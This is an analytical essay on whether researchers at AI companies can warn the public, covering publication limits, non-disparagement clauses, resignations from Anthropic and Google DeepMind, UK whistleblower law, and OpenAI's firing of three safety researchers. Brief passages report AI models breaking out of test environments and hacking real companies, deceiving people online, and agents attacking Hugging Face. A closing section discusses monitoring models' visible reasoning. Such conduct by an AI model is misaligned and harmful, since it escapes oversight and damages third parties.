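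Less than a month later, on 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind stopped some papers altogether. Carlini's essay supports the newspaper's account, but the two are not fully independent if he was one of the seven scientists.

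Much of this had an ordinary commercial purpose. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher said in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Stopping researchers from publishing a better training method takes away some of their scientific freedom, but it doesn't necessarily keep a warning from the public.

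Other papers are harder to explain as trade secrets. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Embarrassment could explain only the first decision. In the second case, DeepMind may have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing Google's weaknesses. If both companies hold back for that reason, neither will publish flaws in the other's models that users would want to know about.

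Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recalls that DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field. She also covers an analysis by the data company Zeki, whose founder noted that DeepMind's recruitment and retention worsened at about the time it tightened its rules. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026.

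The ratio is poor evidence that the rules drove people away. It covers a period that began almost two years before the Financial Times report, and the current and former staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned higher pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public. In the latest twelve months, 60% of those who left went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Some may have expected easier review there, as Carlini did, but most of them probably weren't leaving industry to speak freely.

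### Do the companies suppress research on risk?

AI companies publish a lot of research on risk, which counts against concluding from these cases that they hide it. In the same week as the Financial Times report, DeepMind released a 145-page paper on severe risks from AGI, including threats to humanity's existence. The paper was frank enough that the company's critics could use it. One of them, quoted by Fortune (2025), cited the paper's view that AGI could arrive soon and argued that companies were far closer to building such systems than to understanding how to control them.

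DeepMind's executives also talk about the risk of extinction from AI. Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement that the world should treat this risk as seriously as nuclear war. Fortune (2026) reported that she was still saying publicly in August 2026 that the risk wasn't zero. Google DeepMind (2025) promised joint publications on safety and security when it announced a research partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute, but readers can infer little from that promise about which results will appear.

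These companies do not forbid their staff to discuss the risks of AI. The complaints at OpenAI and DeepMind are mostly about restrictions on findings that would embarrass the company, help a competitor or undermine what it tells governments. A table showing that Gemini does worse than ChatGPT on a safety test could quickly lose Google a customer. A general warning about AGI does much less commercial damage, because it applies equally to every company and may even make the one that gives it look responsible.

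General warnings may even serve a company's interests. eWeek contrasts OpenAI's reported caution about job losses with repeated statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it. Whether or not Sacks was right, Amodei's warnings don't show how Anthropic would treat a paper that made it look bad.

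System cards are the best evidence against the narrower charge, because in them companies report failures of their own models. Brundage's teams helped establish the practice at OpenAI, and a company that wanted to hide every flaw would be unlikely to adopt it. However, the company chooses which tests to describe and how to word the results, and Carlini's complaint about hedging and public relations language was about this kind of control.

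Gebru's dispute is the only one of these in which outsiders can compare the disputed paper with the company's objections to it, and people still disagree about who was right. Brundage and Carlini gave first-hand accounts but didn't name a blocked paper. The reports about OpenAI's economists and DeepMind's rules depend heavily on anonymous staff, who may be describing the worst cases they saw.

It would help if companies published how many papers they delayed or refused each year, but outsiders would also need to know what the refused papers were about and why the companies refused them. If a company approved 495 of 500 papers and the other five all measured flaws in its main product, a refusal rate of 1% would be misleading.

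## Anthropic: public resignations and staff who speak while employed

Carlini went to Anthropic because he expected to publish his safety research more freely there than at Google DeepMind. Anthropic has a reputation for talking openly about the dangers of AI, and some of its staff do so in startling terms. Even so, several of its researchers have resigned with public warnings. Comparing them with colleagues who stayed and said similar things helps show whether anyone has to leave an AI company to warn people.

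### Promises of silence in severance agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, though less coercively than OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that the company had included them in severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had been removing them since 1 June, two weeks after Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements.

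According to McCandlish, Anthropic never tied anyone's vested equity to such a promise. So someone who refused to sign normally gave up only severance pay, which companies usually offer to people they dismiss or lay off. One person who left in mid-2023 said that Anthropic hadn't offered him an agreement. Forum users asked how many people had received one and whether they included staff who resigned, but McCandlish doesn't appear to have answered.

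At least one agreement was also secret. McCandlish wrote that some had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. A former employee replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to mention it. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic wasn't claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement, and that everyone was now free to say they had signed one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected in an exchange collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* that this didn't answer his question of whether Anthropic had asked staff to sign such agreements. McCandlish came close to admitting that it had, and the former employee's account leaves little doubt.

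The clauses may have been boilerplate. The founder of another startup said that both severance templates he had received, one from an investor and one from a law firm, included promises not to criticise the company and to keep the terms private. He thought companies mainly wanted to stop other staff from learning how much severance someone got. But a secret promise not to criticise a company misleads the public, whatever its purpose.

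*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of backing away from the clauses only after OpenAI was criticised. The dates fit. McCandlish gave a different reason, that the company had recognised a conflict between the clauses and its mission, but the news about OpenAI could easily have prompted it to examine them.

Anthropic's first release of former staff was narrower than OpenAI's. Anthropic promised not to enforce the old clauses against people who raised safety concerns, but left it unclear whether it would enforce them over other criticism. It also kept any agreements in which both sides had promised silence. The former employee who had described his secret clause later reported that Anthropic had released him from the whole clause.

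### What the company promises now

Anthropic's current rule is in the governance section of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations on candidates, employees or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Its agreements may still contain a non-disparagement clause, but the clause can't stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that it exists.

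The promise doesn't define what counts as a safety concern. Ruth could certainly call a published safety report thin. It is less clear whether the promise would protect someone who attacked Anthropic's military work or objected to a plan to put ads in its chatbot, as Hitzig did at OpenAI. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy if its board approves and it publishes the changes. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions from February to May 2026. In the first, the company dropped a pledge to halt the development of its models if it couldn't control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

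A larger gap is that the promise covers contracts but not dismissal. An employee who posted on X that Anthropic was irresponsible would break no promise, but this part of the policy doesn't stop the company from firing her for it.

The policy does promise to protect staff from retaliation when they report internally that Anthropic has broken its own safety rules. Staff can report anonymously, and Anthropic published its procedure in December 2025. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, welcomed the publication in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), noting that no scandal or regulator had forced it. AIWI called the policy partial because it left out breaches of the law and other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under policies it hadn't published. A good internal channel may get a problem fixed before it does harm, but it doesn't help someone who wants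 to warn the public.

### Mrinank Sharma's letter

When Sharma resigned in February 2026, he wrote that he wanted to devote himself to "courageous speech". The rest of his letter gives little support for the reading that he hadn't been able to speak courageously at Anthropic. He wrote that he had achieved what he hoped to at the company, Global News reported, and he was proud of his research on why chatbots flatter their users and on how AI could help bioterrorists. He seems to have had poetry in mind rather than campaigning. He planned to move back to Britain and "become invisible", according to The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic and says the ‘world is in peril’*.

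Sharma's one complaint about Anthropic was that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", a difficulty he said he had also seen in himself and in society at large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* interpreted this as suggesting that the company had drifted from its founding principles, and linked the drift to its need to raise billions of dollars and its work with the US Department of Defense. Sharma may have meant that, but the passages quoted in the press don't mention money or the military. They also don't specify whether the pressures had affected a safety test, a product launch or only employees' free time. A current employee could probably have published most of the letter without getting into trouble.

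### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was much blunter. On 8 September 2026 the 27-year-old announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, and "gambling with our lives". By the next day the post had more than 115 million views.

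He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while those at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He considered this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translated the posts into Turkish. The National reported that he asked other researchers to consider using "this moment to call for different conditions".

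In his one claim about speech, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* gives the same passage in Croatian. If he is right, people at AI companies understate the danger, whereas critics who dismiss such warnings as marketing assume that these people exaggerate it. He was describing self-censorship among his seniors, though, and didn't apply the claim to himself. He didn't blame a contract, a reviewer or a manager's order for keeping him quiet, either in the posts or in the remarks that Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* from an interview the next day.

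He seems to have left mainly to stop taking part in AI development. According to Yeniçağ, he didn't want to join an industry-wide rush to build systems that improve themselves. Better pretraining makes models more capable, so by his own reasoning his daily work was increasing the danger. Permission to say so on X wouldn't have changed that. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

Coxon's resignation cost him money, though less directly than the headlines implied. He told Mills that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that equity there starts to vest after six. He therefore gave up equity he had been promised but hadn't yet earned. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had expected to lose units that were already his. Anthropic was preparing to go public, so Coxon probably gave up a good deal. He cited the loss as evidence of his sincerity, saying he no longer had "anything to gain by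 juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, which could give him a motive to damage its competitor, but he attacked both companies in the same sentence. He did so even though he may need OpenAI to include him in a tender offer before he can sell.

He told Mills he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners", and he thought that what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China was helping to justify going ahead. Four months is a short time to judge a company, but his argument needed little inside knowledge. Anyone who had read the companies' public statements could have made it, and a confidentiality agreement would hardly have restrained him.

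### Evan Hubinger's reply

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research into making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), agreed with half of what Coxon had written. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote on X, adding that people at Anthropic really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

Hubinger's estimate doesn't quite support Coxon's timing. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of this decade, roughly four years away, but Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger probably doesn't think it is spread evenly, since The Straits Times reported that he considered the risk from current models low.

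A figure like 10% is less unusual in the field than it sounds. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) described a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems.

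Hubinger and Coxon disagreed about whether it is acceptable to keep building AI when you don't know how to make it safe and expect a less careful competitor to build it if you stop. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Coxon considered Anthropic's efforts genuine, according to The Straits Times. They could both be right about the facts, since a company can try its best at something it shouldn't be attempting. Coxon thought that no company could develop superintelligence responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, while Hubinger was evidently willing to keep working in the meantime.

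While defending Anthropic, Hubinger, its head of alignment science, admitted that the company didn't know how to control the technology it was trying to build. The admission was damaging because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that, Nolan reported, could approach $2 trillion. Some people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, but that theory fits a general warning much better than it fits "we do not yet have a plan".

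The head of Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team also replied to Coxon, stressing that he was speaking for himself, not the company. As Nolan reported, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, that senior employees are the most worried, and that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that researchers still have only methods that can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. He mentioned recent cases in which models broke out of their test environments and hacked real companies, and attributed them to "multiple developers". Anthropic was one of them. He wrote about the industry, whereas Coxon had named two companies and called them irresponsible.

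Neither company immediately commented on Coxon's posts, according to The National, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have punished the two employees who answered him.

### Joe Benton's move to METR

Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. He had planned to explain his decision eventually, and Coxon's posts prompted him to do it sooner. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building, and that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person.

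He left to assess AI systems from outside at METR, a job that didn't exist inside the company. He argued that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He also doubted that governments would be willing to slow AI development while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving and how close they were to building AI that improves itself, to report accidents and near misses under stricter rules, and to let independent assessors check whether they met minimum safety standards.

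An employee could recommend all of this, but Benton couldn't be an independent assessor of Anthropic while it paid him. The company's policy bars outside reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in it, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. Benton doesn't say in his essay whether he kept any shares. If he did, he would have to sell them before reviewing one of those reports.

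Benton's criticism of Anthropic was milder than Coxon's. "This is not about one particular company," he wrote. He noted that Anthropic's models had deceived people on the internet, and thought it was partly luck that the company hadn't had an accident as bad as OpenAI's, in which hundreds of AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Like Hubinger's colleague, he blamed competition for the underinvestment in safety. Benton had already left Anthropic when he criticised the whole industry, so people who write this way aren't necessarily afraid of their employer. Some think competition is the main problem. He may also have wanted to keep a good relationship with Anthropic for his new job, as Barnes did with OpenAI.

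### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Staff at AI companies had made a similar request while still employed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support a mechanism to help "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The National. Nolan puts the number at more than 1,300, probably because people kept signing. The signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Financial Express reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. It also reported several resignations from Google DeepMind around the time of Coxon's.

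By contrast, only five current employees signed the "right to warn" letter of June 2024, four of them anonymously. AI had become more capable by 2026 and the public more worried, so some of the difference must come from changed opinions. But the two letters also asked for different things. The 2024 letter called on companies to stop silencing their staff, and a manager could read a signature as an accusation. The 2026 letter was addressed to the government, and Anthropic employees who signed it were agreeing with their chief executive.

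The letter is therefore good evidence that staff are allowed to campaign for a slowdown, one of the things Brundage and others had left to do more freely. It doesn't show much about how a company treats staff who campaign for something its leaders oppose, such as a law forbidding the company to train its next model.

### Warning about AI and criticising an employer

Suppose Ruth works at Anthropic and drafts four posts. In the first, she writes that AI could kill everyone, and in the second, that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence. In the third, she calls the company irresponsible and says it shouldn't train its next model. In the fourth, she reveals that Anthropic cut a safety test from six weeks to nine days.

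Hubinger has published the equivalent of the first two under his own name and kept his job. Her confidentiality agreement forbids the fourth, whether she stays or leaves. Resigning might matter only for the third, because it uses no secrets and breaks no contract but could still get her fired. Coxon posted something like it as he left, but neither of the colleagues who answered him while still at Anthropic went that far.

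Several current Anthropic employees endorsed Coxon's concern about extinction, and Hubinger defended the company while doing so. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) makes them sound more critical than they were, because it says that Coxon attacked Anthropic's safety practices and that several colleagues then endorsed his concerns.

Curi did find current employees who criticise their own leaders. The clearest example comes from OpenAI, where some researchers publicly criticised a political group that campaigns for the AI industry and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had funded. He later dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Staff also said they had helped to push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the rapid progress of the company's technology drove its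 policy. The researchers may be overestimating their influence.

So staff can sometimes blame the company as well as describe the risk. According to Curi, AI companies let researchers post fairly freely on X, and the best researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company will tolerate a lot from someone it can't replace, but Ruth can't count on the same tolerance, because she is good at her job but could be replaced in a month or two. Curi also took OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, the day before her report appeared, as a sign that the company's tolerance had limits.

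Fear of dismissal is only one possible reason why nobody at Anthropic wrote what Coxon did. People who believe their employer is gambling with everyone's lives tend to leave, as he did after four months, and those who remain mostly think the company is doing more good than harm. Hubinger may have called Anthropic well-meaning because he believes it. If everyone who disagrees with him resigns, the remaining staff will sound loyal even if the company would never punish criticism.

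Resigning also attracts attention that speaking from inside does not. Benton wrote that Hubinger had been working on these problems for almost a decade, so Hubinger had presumably long been worried about them. Newspapers around the world quoted his estimate when he gave it in reply to someone who had just quit.

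## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticising the company

Some of Google DeepMind's staff in Britain have contracts with a non-disparagement clause that bars them from criticising Google while they work there and for the rest of their lives. The clause became public in October 2026. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many of them had to sign it to get the job. Unlike Anthropic researchers, such as Coxon, they are not free to resign and then say they think the company is irresponsible.

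OpenAI had backed a similar promise with a threat to people's equity. Google has less financial power over people who leave, because they can sell their shares without its help. It would probably have to sue a former employee who criticised it to enforce the clause. But people leaving OpenAI could refuse to sign, at the risk of losing their equity, whereas DeepMind recruits gave up the right to criticise Google when they joined, before they knew what they might want to say about it.

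### How the clause came to light

Andreas Kirsch, a former senior research scientist at DeepMind, has said that he objected to the clause internally in September 2026, in a formal protected disclosure, and that nothing changed. He resigned in early October and posted the clause on X on 21 October. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK, he wrote that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and makes no exception for protected disclosures.

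On the same day, the BBC published an interview with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had just left DeepMind. She said her contract in principle barred her for life from criticising Google. She criticised it anyway because she thought it important for the public to know what the company was doing, according to Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ* (2026).

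Liguori also told the BBC that her former colleagues were scared of retaliation. "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak," she said, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it had dedicated channels for staff to raise concerns safely, and strict policies against retaliation. Liguori was describing current employees, who would have had reason to be careful even without the clause because they could lose their jobs. Her remark is therefore weak evidence of the clause's own effect.

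The interview seems to have surprised some of her colleagues. Staff in Britain checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion of it on an internal messaging platform. Some criticised it openly, and others posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. The Washington Post reported the protest on 3 November, after reviewing one of the contracts and interviewing two current employees, who withheld their names for fear of the company's reaction. The promise in that contract had no expiry date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026).

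### Why Liguori and Kirsch resigned

Liguori and Kirsch resigned over Google's military work. In April 2026 Google had agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement restricted domestic mass surveillance, as well as autonomous weapons that lacked appropriate human oversight, but critics doubted that Google could check what happened on a classified network.

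Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal. In May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of a bid for union representation, hoping to end the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries. The vote shows how strongly the organised opponents felt, but union members were not a random sample of DeepMind's staff.

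Liguori had spent three years using machine learning to help electrical grids route power more efficiently. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, published by HR NEWS, describes how she became an organiser. She learned about Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government when the company fired American staff who had protested against it in 2024. In February 2026 she helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's London office. After the Pentagon deal, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working for a while, and eventually decided that petitions weren't enough.

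The American programme Democracy Now! asked her how her resignation differed from those of people who fear that a superintelligent system might turn on humanity. She answered that the danger lay in "a specific human choice" to put AI into military systems without limits. In her view, attention to "rogue" models lets executives avoid blame for decisions they are making now. Her objections went beyond the military, since her farewell letter also called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea". But counting her among the researchers who quit over the risk of losing control of AI would misrepresent her, because she explicitly rejected that view.

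Kirsch was closer to those researchers. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI, and that its oversight wasn't good enough for military and classified work or for developing superintelligence safely in the future, according to Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială*. On this view, a company that couldn't refuse a customer's use of today's models would be a poor choice to control much more powerful ones.

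Neither of them seems to have left mainly in order to speak. According to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026), Liguori did write in her letter that accepting silence diminishes a person, and that she had felt pressure at work to deny who she was or keep it private. That sounds more like the strain of working somewhere that offended her conscience than a complaint about a contract. She had also already spoken to the press as an employee. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, she told Bloomberg that Google had answered workers' concerns about the Pentagon deal by encouraging them to trust its leaders, "but it's all left very broad". After she resigned, she went much further and told the BBC she felt ashamed to work at Google.

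### What current staff say they can't tell the public

The two current employees who spoke to The Washington Post connected the clause to warnings about AI. One said that AI was changing very fast and that the public "wants to know and deserves to know" about it. According to NDTV, the employee added that people often learn about harms and potential harms only from insiders who speak up. An employee also argued that people who work on the technology should help shape where it goes, because it could greatly affect humanity and democracy.

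This is a good argument for letting insiders speak, but the clause isn't the only thing stopping them. Suppose Ruth, the safety researcher, works for DeepMind in London and has signed the clause. If Google deleted it, her confidentiality agreement would still cover the company's unpublished test results. It would probably also cover most of the hidden harms the employee had in mind.

Deleting the clause would mainly free former staff to give their opinion of public information. That would still be useful, because a safety report can run to hundreds of pages and few outsiders can tell which missing test matters. If someone who used to run such tests says that the report leaves out the important one, a journalist or a legislator knows what to ask.

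### What British law protects

UK law limits clauses like this one. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer void so far as it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must disclose information and reasonably believe both that disclosing it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several listed failures, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to health and safety.

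Suppose DeepMind's tests find that a new model gives beginners reliable instructions for making a nerve agent, and Ruth's manager decides to release it without a fix. Ruth tells the company's senior executives. She is disclosing information, and she can reasonably believe that it shows a danger to people's health and that reporting it is in the public interest. Section 43J applies to both the non-disparagement clause and her confidentiality agreement, so Google couldn't use either against her for this, however insulting her manager found the report.

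British law is broader than California's SB 53 in some respects. Ruth doesn't need to belong to a special class of safety staff. She doesn't need to foresee more than 50 deaths or serious injuries either, because the Act covers danger to the health or safety of any individual. She also doesn't have to prove that Google broke a law.

Now suppose she resigns and writes in a newspaper, "Google DeepMind's leaders care more about beating OpenAI than about keeping people safe." The clause plainly forbids this. The sentence contains no information that tends to show a crime, a breach of duty or a particular danger, so it probably isn't a protected disclosure and section 43J wouldn't help her. Her opinion may still be right, and many readers would want to hear it from a former employee.

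She could improve her position by adding what she knows about the nerve agent tests, but her protection would then depend partly on whom she tells. The Act makes it fairly easy to report to an employer or the right regulator and harder to go to the press. A worker who tells a journalist must normally believe the information is substantially true, act reasonably and not be seeking personal gain. Usually she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The rules are looser for exceptionally serious failures. Omar, who had no clear protection when he gave a journalist similar results in California, might have some in London if he met these conditions.

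The remarks that made the clause famous are harder to classify than Ruth's. Liguori said she was ashamed to work at Google, which describes a feeling and is very unlikely to count as a protected disclosure. Kirsch's statement that Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's use of its models was more factual, and he could argue that it pointed to a danger to people. A court might accept that argument or decide that he was criticising a lawful business decision.

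Kirsch complained that the clause made no exception for protected disclosures, but the law makes that exception whether or not Google writes it down. Still, an employee who reads the contract sees a ban on all criticism, and may not learn that part of it is void without knowing about section 43J or paying a lawyer who does. The section sets no penalty for including such a term, so employers have little reason to correct it. The US securities rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers invoked is stricter, because the agreement itself can violate it.

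### How a doubtful clause can still deter

One of the current employees doubted that Google could enforce the ban. "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people," the employee told The Washington Post. Intimidation may not have been the reason, because a lawyer may have copied the clause from an old template without thinking about AI or the lifetime term. But the clause could intimidate people whether or not anyone at Google meant it to.

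After she resigns, Ruth wants to publish her essay about DeepMind's leaders, for which the newspaper will pay £300. She thinks there is only a 2% chance that Google would sue, and she is certain she would win. Defending the case would cost her £150,000, of which she would get back £100,000, so she would lose £50,000 even if she won. Her expected loss is 2% of that, or £1,000, which is more than three times her fee. She also can't spread the risk over hundreds of lawsuits, as a large company can, so she would either pay nothing or lose a large part of her savings. Most of the benefit of her essay would go to its readers.

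Ruth might publish anyway, because she thinks the subject is important. But she might leave out a paragraph, or tell herself that someone else will write something similar. A lawyer would probably advise her to be careful, since the lawyer loses nothing if she says less. All of this could happen without Google sending her a letter or even knowing that she exists.

Liguori and Kirsch criticised Google despite the clause, so it didn't stop everyone. Their criticism doesn't show how many people it did stop, because people who stay quiet don't give interviews. Those who break a promise like this are likely to be the angriest, or the ones best able to withstand a dispute with the company.

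There is also little evidence that the clause has kept people quiet. Some staff discovered it only after Liguori's interview, so it can't have deterred them before then, though the publicity may have made it a deterrent since. The two who spoke to The Washington Post stayed anonymous, but Google could dismiss them, so they had good reason to do so whatever their contracts said about criticising the company after they left. The best evidence would come from former employees who held back because of the clause. None appear to have said publicly that they did, though saying so would itself be a criticism of Google.

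### Other people who left Google DeepMind in 2026

Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June over the same Pentagon deal. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that, according to Turner, senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't sign. In an essay for Transformer, he criticised Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist: "I think he could have stopped the deal, yet he did not." Turner argued that the contract appeared to violate a pledge that Dean and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had taken, and that people who had taken it should explain how they could stay at Google, explain why they no longer held to it, or quit.

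A ban on all criticism would cover Turner's essay, which is much sharper than anything Hinton said about Google after leaving. It is unclear whether Turner had signed the clause. If he had, he is a third person who ignored it; otherwise, his essay is an example of what a former DeepMind researcher says when he hasn't made such a promise.

Bilal Chughtai, Josh Engels and Robert O'Callahan left DeepMind in August and September 2026 and warned publicly about AI itself, whereas Liguori and Kirsch mainly objected to what Google was selling and to whom. It is unclear whether any of the three had the clause, which is known only from British contracts, or whether they left partly to speak freely. Their departures are therefore poor evidence about the clause in either direction.

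Even if they had all signed it, the clause would have restricted them less than it restricted Liguori. Writing that Google shouldn't have signed a contract certainly disparages Google, but a warning that AI could escape human control and that every company is moving too fast may not disparage Google in particular. Non-disparagement clauses therefore tend to allow general warnings but restrict complaints about a particular company's decision, which are usually the ones the company could act on.

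### Google's response

Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility, and that it had recently updated its terms for new hires, "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". New staff can therefore criticise the company once they leave, but still not while they work there.

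The change didn't apply to existing contracts. Google didn't say in its statement whether it would amend them, and it doesn't appear to have amended them since. Current staff told The Washington Post that they wanted the clause removed from their contracts too, so they could be sure of their legal position.

Spider's Web points out that Google's promise not to use the clause isn't the same as deleting it from a signed contract. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to use its contractual rights if someone has relied on it, so Google would find it hard to sue Ruth for an essay she published while the promise stood. But a company can often withdraw such a promise by giving reasonable notice. New managers might do that in 2031, and Ruth would then have to worry about her next essay. If Google deleted the clause, it would need her consent to put it back.

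The result is an odd difference between earlier and later hires. Suppose two DeepMind engineers in London, one hired in 2024 and the other in November 2026, both resign in 2028 and write the same article about Google. The later hire never promised to keep quiet after leaving. The earlier hire did, and is relying on a message from an executive who may have left by then, despite having seen two more years of the company's decisions and probably having more to say.

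It is unclear what Google gains from this arrangement. A company can give up its own rights without negotiating, so Google would not have to rewrite each contract. OpenAI released hundreds of former staff by email within days in 2024, though imperfectly. Google may worry that a release would weaken other terms in the same contracts, or it may not have got round to issuing one. It may also want to keep the option of acting against a former employee who says something seriously damaging, as current staff suspect.

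Some caution about critics is reasonable, but it doesn't require a lifetime ban. As Spider's Web notes, criticising an employer doesn't make an employee impartial, and the employee may misjudge a risk or simply dislike a lawful decision. If Ruth writes something unfair about DeepMind, Google can reply in public, and it can sue for defamation if she makes a false and seriously damaging claim. It can still protect its secrets through the confidentiality agreement.

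The order of events also bears on how well Google's internal channels work. Kirsch used one in September and, by his account, achieved nothing. He went public on 21 October, and nine days later Google promised not to enforce the clause. The publicity probably led to that promise, but it may not have led to the change in new contracts, which Google described only as recent. Google may have begun that work before the interviews, perhaps because of Kirsch's internal disclosure. If the disclosure did prompt it, the channel worked, but slowly and without anyone telling Kirsch.

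## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026 after investigating a leak, whereas Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch chose when to leave Google. OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they shared no secrets, and believe they lost their jobs for pressing the company on safety. Much of the dispute is about their contact with one outside researcher, which is less public than a resignation letter or a newspaper interview.

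### What the three were working on

Current AI models write out much of their reasoning before they act, so people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. The three researchers feared that companies would adopt new designs that hide more of this reasoning. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

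By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He told The Wall Street Journal that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He said he had also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. The Journal's report also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

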